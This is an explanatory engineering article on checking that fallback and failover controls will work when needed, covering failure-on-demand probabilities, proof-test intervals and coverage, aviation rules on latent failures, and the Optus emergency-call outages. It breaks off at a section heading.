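# Verifying that failover and fallback controls in autonomous systems will work when needed

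## What it means for a fallback to work when needed

A fallback is a control that takes over, stops a system or reduces its operation to a safe level when the primary, the component that normally does the work, cannot continue. One example is the valve in a gas cooker that closes when the flame goes out. Robotaxis, aircraft, cloud services and nuclear plants all have fallbacks, most of which are idle nearly all the time. Engineers therefore have to judge whether a fallback will work long before they see it in use.

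Failover is a fallback that keeps the same work going, on a standby component or by another route. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *failover* as an automatic switch to a standby system, typically without human intervention or warning. For example, a mains-powered smoke alarm with a battery inside keeps working when the mains fails. Some fallbacks keep only part of the work going. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* lists "fail soft", in which a computer system drops non-essential processing when a failure is imminent.

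Request routing can provide failover for individual requests by sending them down another path when the usual one is unavailable. Mobile phones do this with emergency calls. If the caller's own operator cannot carry the call, the phone should connect to another operator's tower, which the industry calls camping on. This failed on a large scale at the Australian operator Optus in November 2023 and again in September 2025, for different reasons.

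### Need and readiness

A demand is an occasion on which the fallback is actually needed. How often demands come depends on the primary and on the world around it. Whether the fallback does its job when a demand comes is a separate question, and it needs separate evidence. Readiness is the probability that the fallback does its job, given a demand. Engineers usually quote the complement, the probability of failure on demand (PFD), averaged over time. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a set of Norwegian teaching slides, join the two quantities in one line:

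rate of harmful events = demand rate × PFD

With 2 demands a year and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, a system has an average of 0.02 harmful events a year, or one in 50 years. The reciprocal of the PFD, here 100, is the risk reduction factor, which means harmful events are 100 times less frequent than demands. Very different systems can have the same rate of harmful events. A system with one demand in 25 years and a fallback that fails half the time also averages one harmful event in 50 years, but its operator could run it for decades without learning how unreliable the fallback is.

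Two demands a year is slightly too many for the textbook use of this formula. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, recommends PFD only where demands come less than once a year. For more frequent demands, it uses the rate at which the fallback breaks down, because a demand then comes almost as soon as the fallback breaks. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, modelled a two-channel system at intermediate demand rates and found the standard PFD formulas usable but increasingly conservative. So the figure of 50 years is, if anything, a little pessimistic, provided demands arrive independently of the fallback's condition.

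That proviso often fails. The PFD that belongs in the formula is the one conditional on real demands, and a real demand may come from an event that also damages the fallback. Suppose that four demands in five are ordinary, with a PFD of 0.01, and that the fifth comes from something like a flood, which stops the primary and also drowns the standby 96% of the time. The PFD over all real demands is then

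0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.2

and the same system, still with 2 demands a year, suffers a harmful event every 2.5 years. Testing on dry days would never show this, because on dry days the fallback really does fail only once in a hundred tries. A blackout that puts out traffic lights and floods a robotaxi company's remote staff with requests in the same minutes, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025, has this shape.

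The dependence can also be mundane. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook that the Norwegian oil industry uses, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) give the example of a valve that closes at every regular test but fails to close in an emergency because its actuator is too weak for the pressure. They also complain that manufacturers' predictions, which assume near-perfect operating conditions, often put failure rates at a tenth or less of what operators have seen.

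Where real demands are common enough, we can estimate the PFD by counting failures. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) used fire department reports from 2012 to 2016 and found that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of the fires large enough to set them off, and battery-only alarms in 81%. Those are PFDs of 0.06 and 0.19, and they include any failures caused by the fire itself. But an earlier survey that Ahrens cites found that households dealt with 97% of home fires without the fire department, so the reports miss successes such as an alarm that lets someone smother a burning pan early. Monitored alarm systems have the opposite effect, since they often bring the fire service to small fires in which the alarm, by definition, worked. The net direction of the error isn't obvious.

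### The six stages

A single PFD lumps together several things that have to go right in turn:

1. The trigger notices that the primary has failed.
2. The switch transfers control, or the request, to the fallback.
3. The fallback starts.
4. It is strong enough for the situation.
5. It lasts long enough.
6. Control can go back to the primary afterwards.

Readiness is the product of the six probabilities, each conditional on a real demand and on success at the stages before it. If every stage succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 94% of the time, so the PFD is about 0.06. Good evidence about one stage gives an upper bound on readiness but no lower bound, because any of the other stages could still fail.

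The Optus outage of 2023 was partly a failure of the trigger that moves emergency calls to another network. Phones looked for another network when their own operator's towers went off the air. According to the official review, as reported in ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024), Optus's 4G and 5G towers shut down, and emergency calls from phones using them moved to other networks. The 3G towers stayed on the air with no working service behind them. Some phones tried their emergency calls there, got an error signal and never looked for another network, although other networks could have taken the calls.

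Australia's remedy is called tower wilting: a tower that has lost its core network should stop transmitting, so that phones search for another network. Stronger rules on wilting and outage reporting came into force on 1 November 2025, according to the *Opening Statement* of DITRDCSA, the government department responsible for communications. The second outage happened before that, on 18 September, and this time the problem was largely in the transfer. According to RNZ (2025), engineers carrying out an upgrade that day shut down key equipment by a method that did not redirect calls. AAP reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect over about 14 hours.

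Phones could still camp on to another network. How soon a phone does this depends on the handset, on timers in the network and on how the two interact. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports an independent review's finding that Optus had set one of those timers differently from other operators. With a delay of 40-60 seconds, a caller who hangs up after half a minute would never reach the other network. TelSoc's *News and Events* page, from an Australian telecommunications society, treats why so many calls failed to camp on as still unresolved after the review. All 605 calls met the same fault on the same day, so statistically they are much closer to one failed demand than to 605 separate ones, and the 455 failures should not be read as a PFD of 0.75.

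Failures to start have more ordinary causes. Ahrens attributes 51% of the cases in which battery-only smoke alarms stayed silent in a fire large enough to set them off to a missing or disconnected battery, and 32% to a dead one.

An alarm can also go off but be too quiet to hear. A closed lightweight door reduces the sound by 10 to 20 decibels, according to tests that Ahrens describes, and each storey reduces it by roughly another 20. In England, alarms sounded but did not alert anyone in 11–12% of reported home fires between 2013 and 2018. In most of these cases the alarm was not at fault, because a person had already noticed the fire. In about a fifth of the cases, nobody was within earshot.

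Some fields quantify endurance separately. For a fire pump, Lundteigen and Rausand recommend reporting the PFD together with the probability that the pump runs for a specified minimum time, because a pump can start correctly and still fail before the fire is out.

The return to normal is the easiest stage to leave out. Restarting an industrial process after a shutdown has its own hazards. Hauge and colleagues also list cases where staff left a safety loop in override after finishing maintenance. The primary then runs normally, but the fallback is disabled the next time it is needed.

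### What a forced test leaves out

Many tests begin by ordering the fallback to act. Such a test skips the trigger, so it gives no evidence about whether the trigger works. For example, the test button on a household smoke alarm sounds the alarm if the circuitry, horn and battery are working, according to the manual from Kidde, a manufacturer. Pressing it doesn't test whether smoke can get past dust or paint into the sensing chamber.

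Professionals use different tests for the different parts. In *Tried and Tested*, Hammerberg (2022) distinguishes a test of the circuits to the control panel, a smoke entry test and a sensitivity test. Hammerberg considers the last the most important because it establishes whether the detector still responds within its rated range. The 2019 edition of the US fire alarm code, quoted in QRFS's *Testing Smoke Detectors with Smoke in a Can*, requires testers to ensure that smoke enters the chamber and produces an alarm. This annual requirement exempts one- and two-family homes, so most houses rely on the test button.

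Industrial tests have the same gap, though it is less visible. Hauge and colleagues describe technicians who test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port, which will not reveal a blockage in the main ports. Others test a pressure sensor by pressing directly on its diaphragm instead of raising the pressure in the pipe. There are often good reasons for testing this way. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for British safety inspectors, notes that some components cannot survive a test, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, and that testing others would expose workers to toxic or pressurised material. The PFD should still account for the untested part, and Hauge and colleagues add a separate term for failures that only a real demand would reveal.

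When an engineer presses an automated vehicle's stop button on a test track, the test shows that the vehicle can bring itself to a halt, but not whether it would have detected the need to stop.

### Why quiet service is no evidence

A latent failure is a fault in an idle component that nothing reveals until a test or a demand. It makes the ordinary record of a system nearly useless as evidence about its fallback. In a year with no demands, a working fallback and a broken one produce the same observation, namely nothing. The likelihood ratio is 1, and whatever odds one gave at the start of the year that the fallback was sound, the quiet months have not improved them. They have probably made them worse, since, as HSE notes, the probability of an undetected failure grows with time until someone finds and repairs it. (How fast it grows, and what a schedule of tests does to the average, is a matter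 for the mathematics of proof testing.)

Dallas firefighters found something similar in 2011 and 2012 when they returned to homes where alarms with long-life batteries had been installed over the previous decade. Ahrens reports that 84% of the alarms worked in the second-year group, 55% in the fourth-year group and 27% in the sixth-year group. Some alarms were missing, which a householder could in principle have noticed, but many were still on the ceiling and no longer worked.

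Owners are poor judges of whether their alarms will work. For the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), commissioned by the US consumer safety regulator CPSC, interviewers tested 1,314 alarms in 985 homes. An estimated 16% of households had no functional alarm, nearly always because the alarms they owned did not work. Among households that believed all their alarms would work, 16% had at least one with a fault. The same survey found that a third of households never test their alarms, as reported in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024).

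A component that automatically tests itself every minute makes some latent failures visible, but the self-test is evidence only about the faults it can detect. Good service from the primary is no evidence that the fallback works, and it can mislead. In the 2025 Optus outage, ordinary voice calls took another path while emergency calls failed. Staff attributed the early alerts to the upgrade, and AAP reports that Optus and its contractor took 13 hours to understand the problem.

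### Acting when there is no need

A fallback can also go wrong by acting when it isn't needed. Engineers call this spurious activation and measure how many times it happens per year. It usually causes problems. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway signalling system that trips for no reason. Staff then direct trains by hand until they have a full overview, and during that time a person is more likely to let two trains onto the same section of track.

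Design choices affect whether a fault disables a fallback or triggers it unnecessarily. If a safety valve needs hydraulic pressure to close, a loss of pressure is a latent failure that may go unnoticed until the valve is needed. If it needs pressure to stay open, the same loss closes it at once and shuts the plant down unnecessarily. Sensitivity settings involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a fallback faces 2 demands a year and has two possible settings, one with a PFD of 0.01 and 4 spurious activations a year, the other with a PFD of 0.05 and one spurious activation in ten years. The more sensitive setting prevents an extra 0.08 harmful events a year but causes an extra 3.9 needless activations, so it is the better choice only if a harmful event is at least 49 times as bad as a needless activation. That is easy to judge when the harmful event is an explosion and a needless activation loses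 an afternoon of production, but much harder for a car that may stop in a live traffic lane.

The two error rates are hard to reduce together. The current US standard for smoke alarms requires better detection of flaming and smouldering fires, but also limits the alarms' sensitivity with a test that involves broiling hamburgers. When NIST researchers compared newer alarms with older designs in 2024, the newer ones as a group were not clearly better at avoiding false alarms from cooking.

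Spurious activation also raises the PFD when it leads people to disable the device. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens reports, 73% of respondents whose smoke alarm had gone off in the past year attributed it to cooking, and none named a fire. Ahrens notes that people often disable an alarm's power because of unwanted alarms, and a missing or disconnected battery is the most common reason that alarms fail in real fires. A more sensitive alarm may therefore perform worse in a kitchen even if it does better in laboratory tests.

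## Scheduled tests and the mathematics of hidden failures

The interval between tests largely determines how often an idle fallback is already broken when someone needs it. Reliability engineers calculate this with a short formula, and most of the difficulties are in its assumptions.

### A single component

Take an idle component, such as a shut-off valve, and suppose that it develops dangerous latent failures at a constant rate of λ per hour. (A dangerous failure is one that would stop the fallback from doing its job.) If the component worked at the start, the probability that it has failed t hours later is

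PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good while λt is below about 0.1, so the PFD climbs in a nearly straight line. After τ hours a technician tests the component and repairs any failure at once. The PFD drops to zero and starts climbing again, which gives a graph like the teeth of a saw. If demands are equally likely at any moment, what matters is the average height of the teeth:

average PFD ≈ λτ/2

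The reason for the half, as Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, explain it, is that a fault occurs on average midway between two tests and so stays hidden for half the interval. They work an example with λ = 1.6 failures per million hours and a test every year, or 8,760 hours:

0.0000016 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0070

This fallback fails on about one in 143 demands. Testing every two years instead doubles the PFD to 0.014, and testing every ten years raises it to 0.07, with no change to the equipment.

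The formula assumes a constant failure rate, a perfect test and a quick repair. Repair time rarely matters much. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from The 61508 Association, an industry group, adds the mean repair time to τ/2. With yearly tests, τ/2 is 4,380 hours, and an eight-hour repair adds only 8 more. The 120 hours that the slides allow for a large valve would raise the PFD by less than 3%.

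Tests must also happen much more often than demands. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, because tests are meant to find a dangerous failure before a real demand exposes it. A plant can stop meeting this rule without any change to its fallback. Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an article by two engineers at the consultancy exida, warns that this can happen when operators lengthen the time between the planned shutdowns in which they do their full tests.

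Engineers normally estimate the failure rate λ by counting failures. Green and Bell give the example of 750 devices that run for ten years and have 52 failures, 14 of them dangerous. Dividing 14 by the total of 65.7 million operating hours gives 0.21 dangerous failures per million hours. But operators who find latent failures mainly through tests cannot count the ones their tests miss, so an estimate of λ from test records will tend to be too low.

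### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that face infrequent demands into four bands by average PFD:

| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The PFD of Green and Bell's component is in the SIL 2 range if technicians test it every year and in the SIL 1 range if they test it every two years. According to Chemical Processing, a function qualifies for a level only if it also has enough redundancy for that level and evidence that design and manufacturing kept errors out of its components. The PFD calculation covers only random hardware failures.

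### What the test misses

Few tests find every dangerous failure. Suppose that a test has coverage c, meaning that it reveals a share c of the dangerous latent failures, and that the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the component or rebuilds it as good as new, after L hours. The failures that the test can find are subject to the interval τ, and the others to the much longer interval L:

average PFD ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

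For the same component with yearly tests, 90% coverage and a 15-year life, the first term is 0.0063 and the second is 0.0105. The PFD is therefore about 0.017 instead of 0.007, which moves the component from SIL 2 down to SIL 1. More than 60% of that PFD comes from the 10% of failures that the test misses.

The PFD also rises over time, which the overall average does not show. It averages 0.007 in the first year, 0.011 by the fourth, which is too high for SIL 2, and 0.027 in the fifteenth. It rises even though the component passes each test or is repaired after failing it.

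Testing more often does little about this. With monthly tests the first term shrinks to 0.0005, but the second doesn't change and the total is still 0.011. To get back into SIL 2 with yearly tests, the engineers would have to raise coverage to about 97% or rebuild the component every five years.

In Control Global's *SIS*, the engineer William Mostia shows that failures missed by tests contribute more to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) than detectable ones once (1 − c) × L exceeds c × τ, where c is test coverage, L is the component's life and τ is the test interval. With yearly tests and 90% coverage, this happens after nine years. A component with more margin can stay within its safety integrity level (SIL) despite some missed failures. Green and Bell give figures for a component with a failure rate of 0.1 per million hours and yearly tests. Over ten years, its PFD is 0.00044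 with a perfect test and 0.00083 at 90% coverage, both within SIL 3. At 50% coverage, its PFD is 0.0024, which is SIL 2.

The effect on a complete safety function can be large too. The 61508 Association works through a system that protects against excess pressure, with three pressure transmitters, duplicated electronics and two valves. With perfect tests, the system has a risk reduction factor of 717. With coverage of 90% for the transmitters, 98% for the electronics and 85% for the valves, the factor falls to 295. (Formulas for duplicated components need an extra term for common-cause failures, which usually dominates the result.)

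Much therefore depends on coverage, which is hard to estimate. One method is to compare the test procedure with a list of known failure modes. The 61508 Association does this for a shutdown valve, using proportions from OREDA, a reliability database from the offshore oil industry: 32% of failures are failures to close, 24% structural defects, 15% internal leaks, 11% slow operation and 18% "other". A procedure that strokes the valve, times it and inspects it, but includes no leak test, has an estimated coverage of 85%. That figure assumes that visual inspection finds all of the "other" failures, which seems optimistic. If inspection found none of them, coverage would be 67%.

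Chemical Processing gives a range from less than 60% to 99% for full tests, depending on the method. Mostia writes that the percentage is commonly "simply an educated guess". In the 15-year example, a guess of 95% gives a PFD of 0.012 and a guess of 80% gives 0.027, so two competent engineers who agree about the hardware could calculate PFDs that differ by more than a factor of two.

### How often to test

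The formula λτ/2 suggests testing as often as possible. But many tests take the fallback out of action while they last, and a demand that comes during a test finds no protection. If each test takes d hours, the fallback is unavailable for a fraction d/τ of the time, and the average PFD becomes

λτ/2 + d/τ

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − d/τ², to zero gives the best interval:

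τ = √(2d/λ)

For λ = 1.6 per million hours and tests that take two hours, this is about 1,580 hours, or a test every nine or ten weeks. At that interval the two terms are equal and the PFD is 0.0025, about a third of the figure for yearly tests. Testing every week would be worse than testing every year, because the two hours of downtime in every 168 would bring the PFD to 0.012, even though hidden failures would add almost nothing to it.

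The curve is fairly flat near its minimum. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the PFD by only 25%. Because the best interval depends on the square root of λ, an estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the PFD by the same 25%. This tolerance is useful because failure rates are so uncertain.

The calculation applies only if demands can occur during the test. Testing a valve while the plant is shut down means lost production but perhaps no loss of safety. Many plants therefore test at planned shutdowns, even where the formula gives a shorter test interval.

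### Faults that testers cause

Testers can make other mistakes besides forgetting to take a fallback out of bypass. Green and Bell say that a reviewer of a failed test should ask, among other things, whether somebody had isolated the device from the process, disconnected its wires or set it up incorrectly. Any of these could be left over from the previous test.

Suppose a test leaves the fallback disabled with probability q, and the next test reveals the fault. The fallback is then out of action for a fraction q of the intervals between tests, which adds q to the PFD however long the intervals are. For the example component with yearly perfect tests, q has to stay below 0.003 for the PFD to remain in SIL 2. If a crew left the bypass on after one test in a hundred, the PFD would move into SIL 1, and changing the test schedule could not return it to SIL 2.

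Faults that the next test cannot reveal are worse, because they accumulate. If each test has one chance in a thousand of causing such a fault, yearly tests over 15 years add about 0.007 to the average PFD, but monthly tests add about 0.09. A badly calibrated test instrument could cause such a fault, since it would show the same wrong setting as correct every time. Green and Bell require technicians who find a fault in a test instrument to recheck the equipment they tested with it since the last test they know was sound.

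Hardly anyone has good values for q. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, says it is not currently feasible to quantify the probability of maintenance errors. It asks manufacturers to choose tasks that people can reasonably be expected to perform correctly. Mostia attributes many errors to procedures that are too long or confusing, and recommends walking through each procedure with the technicians who will use it and having them sign off on every step. Chemical Processing advises recording the state of the equipment before anyone takes it apart, because a technician may otherwise free a stuck valve during preparation and then record a pass.

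### Partial tests, self-tests and diagnostics

Full tests are expensive and often require a shutdown, so engineers supplement them with cheaper tests that each cover only some of the six stages from trigger to return.

Continuous diagnostics are automatic checks that run while the fallback stays in service. They are most common in electronic parts such as sensors, so they mainly cover the trigger and the electronics that order the switch. They cannot show whether a valve would move. For the failures they do detect, the waiting time of τ/2 almost disappears, leaving only the repair time. The 61508 Association gives the example of a pressure transmitter with 1.3 dangerous failures per million hours, of which diagnostics detect 0.8, or over 60%. For a single transmitter with yearly tests and eight-hour repairs, the detected failures contribute about 0.000006 to the PFD and the undetected ones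 contribute 0.0022, which is nearly all of it.

This depends on somebody acting on the alarm. Chemical Processing gives 24 to 72 hours as a typical limit for taking the device out of service, repairing it and putting it back. The diagnostics must also run much more often than demands occur. According to the article, diagnostics that run 100 times as often as demands get 99% of their nominal credit, and those that run ten times as often get 95%.

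A start-up self-test runs each time the system powers up. It can check memory, wiring and sensor signals, and in some designs it briefly moves an actuator, so it tests the trigger, the switch and sometimes the start. It seldom shows whether the fallback can handle full load or last long enough. Its great advantage is the short interval between tests. For an aircraft system with a self-test before every ten-hour flight and a failure rate of 1.6 per million hours, the failures the test covers contribute at most 0.000008 to the average PFD. A robotaxi that runs for most of the day and rarely powers down would benefit less from such tests than a private car, unless its operator schedules them.

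A partial test operates the fallback part of the way. The usual example is partial stroking, in which a technician or a computer moves a shut-off valve a short distance and back while the plant keeps running. This checks that the valve can start to move, but not that it closes fully, seals against the pressure or closes in time. If the test begins with a direct command to the valve, it also leaves the trigger untested.

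HSE works through an illustrative valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and gets a full test every four years, when the plant shuts down. Its PFD is 0.032. Partial stroking would find a solenoid that fails to release the pressure holding the valve open, or a valve stuck open, which together account for 0.009 failures a year. It would miss a valve that doesn't close fully (0.001 a year) and other unknown failures (0.006 a year). Partial strokes every three months reduce the PFD to 0.015. More frequent strokes cannot reduce it below 0.014, because only the full test can find the remaining 0.007 failures a year.

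Halving the PFD is useful, but HSE's example assumes that the full test finds every failure. If it misses some, partial-stroke tests won't find them either, because they only check more often for failures that the full test would have found anyway. Control Global calls it bad engineering practice to use partial tests to make up for poor coverage in the full test.

Full tests during a shutdown cover the most stages. They can run from the sensor to the closed valve, and according to Chemical Processing they are sometimes the only way to detect a leak or measure the response time. But the pipe may be cold and empty, which can leave doubt about whether the valve is strong enough for a real emergency. These tests also end with the system actually returning to service.

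### How the rules limit hidden failures

Airlines began to treat hidden failures as a separate maintenance problem in the 1970s. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report that Nowlan and Heap of United Airlines wrote for the US Department of Defense, gave special treatment to functions whose failure the crew would not notice during normal duties. Maintenance planners first look for a task that prevents the failure, such as replacing the part at a fixed age. If no such task is effective, they must schedule a failure-finding task, which checks whether the item still works. If a component's failure is obvious and harmless, they may wait for it to break.

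ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a latent-fault metric to measure the share of hardware faults, weighted by failure rate, that do not stay latent. A fault counts toward this share if it is harmless, a safety mechanism detects it, or the driver notices it. The metric excludes faults that could violate a safety goal on their own, which the standard handles separately. The reference target is at least 90% for the highest of the standard's four integrity levels, 80% for the next and 60% for the one below. The metric is similar to test coverage, but including harmless faults makes it higher. In a vehicle with no driver, self-tests or remote monitoring would presumably have to detect the faults a driver would have noticed.

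The rules for large aircraft are stricter about how long a failure can stay hidden. Until 2024, US regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophic accident. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule effective 26 September 2024, changed this by amending 14 CFR 25.1309, the general requirement for aircraft systems. The rule defines a significant latent failure as one that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more specific failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures as far as practical, and otherwise minimise how long they can stay hidden. A system is exempt if it would meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic conditions even with the latent failure present.

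Where just two failures can cause a catastrophe, and either could stay latent for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show three further things:

- adding more fault tolerance is impractical
- once any single latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of the catastrophe is "remote"
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000

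To check the last condition for a single latent failure, engineers multiply its rate, λ, by the exposure time, τ, which is the longest time between confirmations that the item works. The product, λτ, is the peak of the sawtooth curve, not the average, λτ/2. For a component with 1.6 failures per million hours, λτ reaches 1 in 1,000 after 625 hours, so an airliner that flies ten hours a day would need a check about every two months.

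The FAA's guidance shows how this fits with the older requirement that a catastrophic failure condition have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. If the latent failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the other failure must have a rate of about one in a million per hour:

10⁻⁶ × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁹

If the other component fails ten times as often, the limit on the latent failure tightens to 1 in 10,000. The billion-hour target alone would have allowed a backup that is broken a tenth of the time, behind a primary that fails once in 100 million hours. That combination also gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the aircraft would depend on the primary alone on one flight in ten. Unlike most safety targets, the limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore restricts how often the backup can be broken, however rarely it is needed.

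The FAA first proposed applying the limit to every significant latent failure. Avionics maker Garmin objected that manufacturers would have to meet it even where three, four or five failures had to coincide. The final rule makes the limit binding only for pairs of failures. For other latent failures, the FAA's guidance accepts meeting the limit as one way to comply, and another is to show that the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight. The guidance also allows exceptions where meeting the limit would require complex or invasive work on the flight line, because such work would raise the risk of incorrect maintenance, the same trade-off as with q.

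The corresponding European specification is CS-25, from the aviation regulator EASA. According to the FAA, EASA added criteria for latent failures in January 2020, and the FAA revised its own proposal to match them. Both regulators now apply the 1-in-1,000 limit to pairs of failures. Some differences remain. For example, CS-25 lacks the FAA's exemption for systems that stay within the limits with the latent failure already present. The FAA does not expect this to matter much in practice.

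In its guidance, the FAA prefers monitoring that reports a failure when it happens, then self-tests or quick checks by the pilot, and only then scheduled maintenance checks at long intervals. If an aircraft depends on a scheduled check to stay within the limits, the manufacturer can make the check a certification maintenance requirement, which becomes part of the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. Monitors can also fail without any warning. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a failure of its warning must be extremely improbable.

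### Faults without a rate

Many physical faults fit a constant λ poorly. Mostia lists blocked pipes, corrosion, erosion and sticking valves, all of which depend on time and on conditions in the plant. If the failure rate grows in proportion to the time since the last test, as it might for a valve that slowly seizes when nobody moves it, the average PFD grows with the square of the test interval, so doubling the interval quadruples it. Wear has a similar effect over a component's life. The usual calculation assumes that operators replace parts before they wear out. Chemical Processing puts the useful life of a solenoid at three to five years and that of some valves at three to ten, so a 15-year calculation for such parts would be meaningless without a rebuild during that period.

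Design errors and software faults don't fit the formula, because they are present from the first day or from the day of an update rather than arising at some moment between tests. They cause a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. The timer that Optus had set differently from other operators was a fault of this kind, and a yearly check that the equipment was working would have missed it every time. For such a fault, the PFD is the share of real demands that meet the triggering conditions, so it doesn't rise between tests or fall to zero after one. If the standby runs the same software as the primary, both have the fault.

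Under the definitions in the FAA's guidance, errors may cause failures but do not count as failures, and failure rates do not include them. For simple systems, the FAA accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For complex or highly integrated systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because there are too many to test. The FAA accepts development assurance for these systems instead, a planned process of checking requirements, design and code that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. This process gives grounds for confidence that engineers found and corrected the errors, but it does not produce a failure rate λ. A calculated PFD of 0.001 for a computer that performs a failover therefore accounts for failures in its circuits but not errors in its program.

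## What a run of successful tests can prove

Errors in a program have no failure rate λ, but a fallback that contains them still has a probability of failure on demand (PFD). A run of successful tests can put an upper limit on the PFD. Testers can set this limit without understanding how the fallback works internally, but they need many tests, and the number grows in proportion to the strength of the claim.

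### Counting successes

If a fallback has a PFD of p and the tests are independent of each other, the probability that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01, the fallback would pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so a hundred successes are poor evidence that the PFD is below 0.01. It would pass 299 in a row just under 5% of the time. After 299 successes, testers can therefore claim a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence, meaning that a fallback with a PFD of 0.01 or worse had at most one chance in 20 of doing so well. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

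n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| PFD claimed | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Time needed at one test a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 82 years |

Extra confidence is cheap by comparison. Going from 95% to 99% for a PFD of 0.01 raises the count from 299 to 459.

Good fallbacks often fail this kind of trial. One with a PFD of 0.001, ten times better than the claim, has about a one in four chance of failing at least one of the 299 tests. Testers who plan to tolerate one failure need 473 tests. They can't switch to this plan after seeing a failure, because that would give bad fallbacks a second chance to pass, which the calculation doesn't account for.

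A confidence of 95% is also not a 95% probability that the claim is true. Suppose that 99 designs out of 100 have a PFD of 0.01 and the other one never fails. The perfect design would pass 299 tests, but about five of the others would too, so a design that passed would have only a 17% chance of being the perfect one. To calculate a probability from test results, an assessor needs a prior, which is an estimate of how likely each possible PFD was before the tests.

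### How the tests must resemble real demands

These counts hold only if the tests come from the same mix of situations as real demands and nobody changes the fallback. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) adds that someone must be able to judge correctly whether each test succeeded.

Tests give no evidence about situations they leave out, such as floods when every test was run on a dry day. They can support a claimed failure probability of 0.01 per demand only if those situations make up less than 1% of real demands.

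A bridge that carries 100 tonnes will carry 50, but software that passes a harsh test may still fail under milder conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that software fails on particular combinations of events, not under too much of some identifiable stress. They knew of no way to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a reliability for another.

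It can be hard to judge whether a fallback succeeded when its action changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in an automated vehicle that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, for example by switching to a minimal-risk fallback. If the vehicle brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation.

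Salako and Muhammad invent a log of 50,000 decisions in which a monitor intervened needlessly twice and failed to intervene when needed twice. The overall error rate is only 0.00008, but if just 100 situations called for an intervention, the monitor missed two of those 100, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02. If the log recorded only "success" or "failure", assessors could calculate the error rate but not the PFD. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

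The tests also need to be independent trials. A thousand tests in one afternoon on one test track may be closer to one trial than to a thousand, like the 605 emergency calls in the 2025 Optus outage. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models software whose chance of failing depends on whether it failed on the previous run.

### Software updates

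On a strict reading, any change to the software resets the count of successful tests to zero. A company that updates its vehicles every two weeks would need 214 successful tests a day to show again, before the next update, that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.001.

Even a small update can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have detected. If an update has a 1% chance of disabling the fallback completely, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) straight after the update is at least 0.01, even if the old version passed a million tests. One end-to-end test would reveal that the fallback was completely disabled, but it would take about 1,500 tests to rule out, with 95% confidence, a new fault that affects one demand in 500.

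A bug fix is also a change, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad one could reduce reliability by any amount. Running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix, they say. Fixing faults does improve most programs, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that appear most often get fixed first. In test data they analyse from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

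Some recent methods carry evidence over from one version to the next. Salako and Muhammad describe two, in which the assessor either assumes that the change was an improvement or combines the old operating record with some prior confidence that the software has no faults. Either method could greatly reduce testing, but the assessor then has to defend the assumption without relying on the old tests.

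### Where testing runs out

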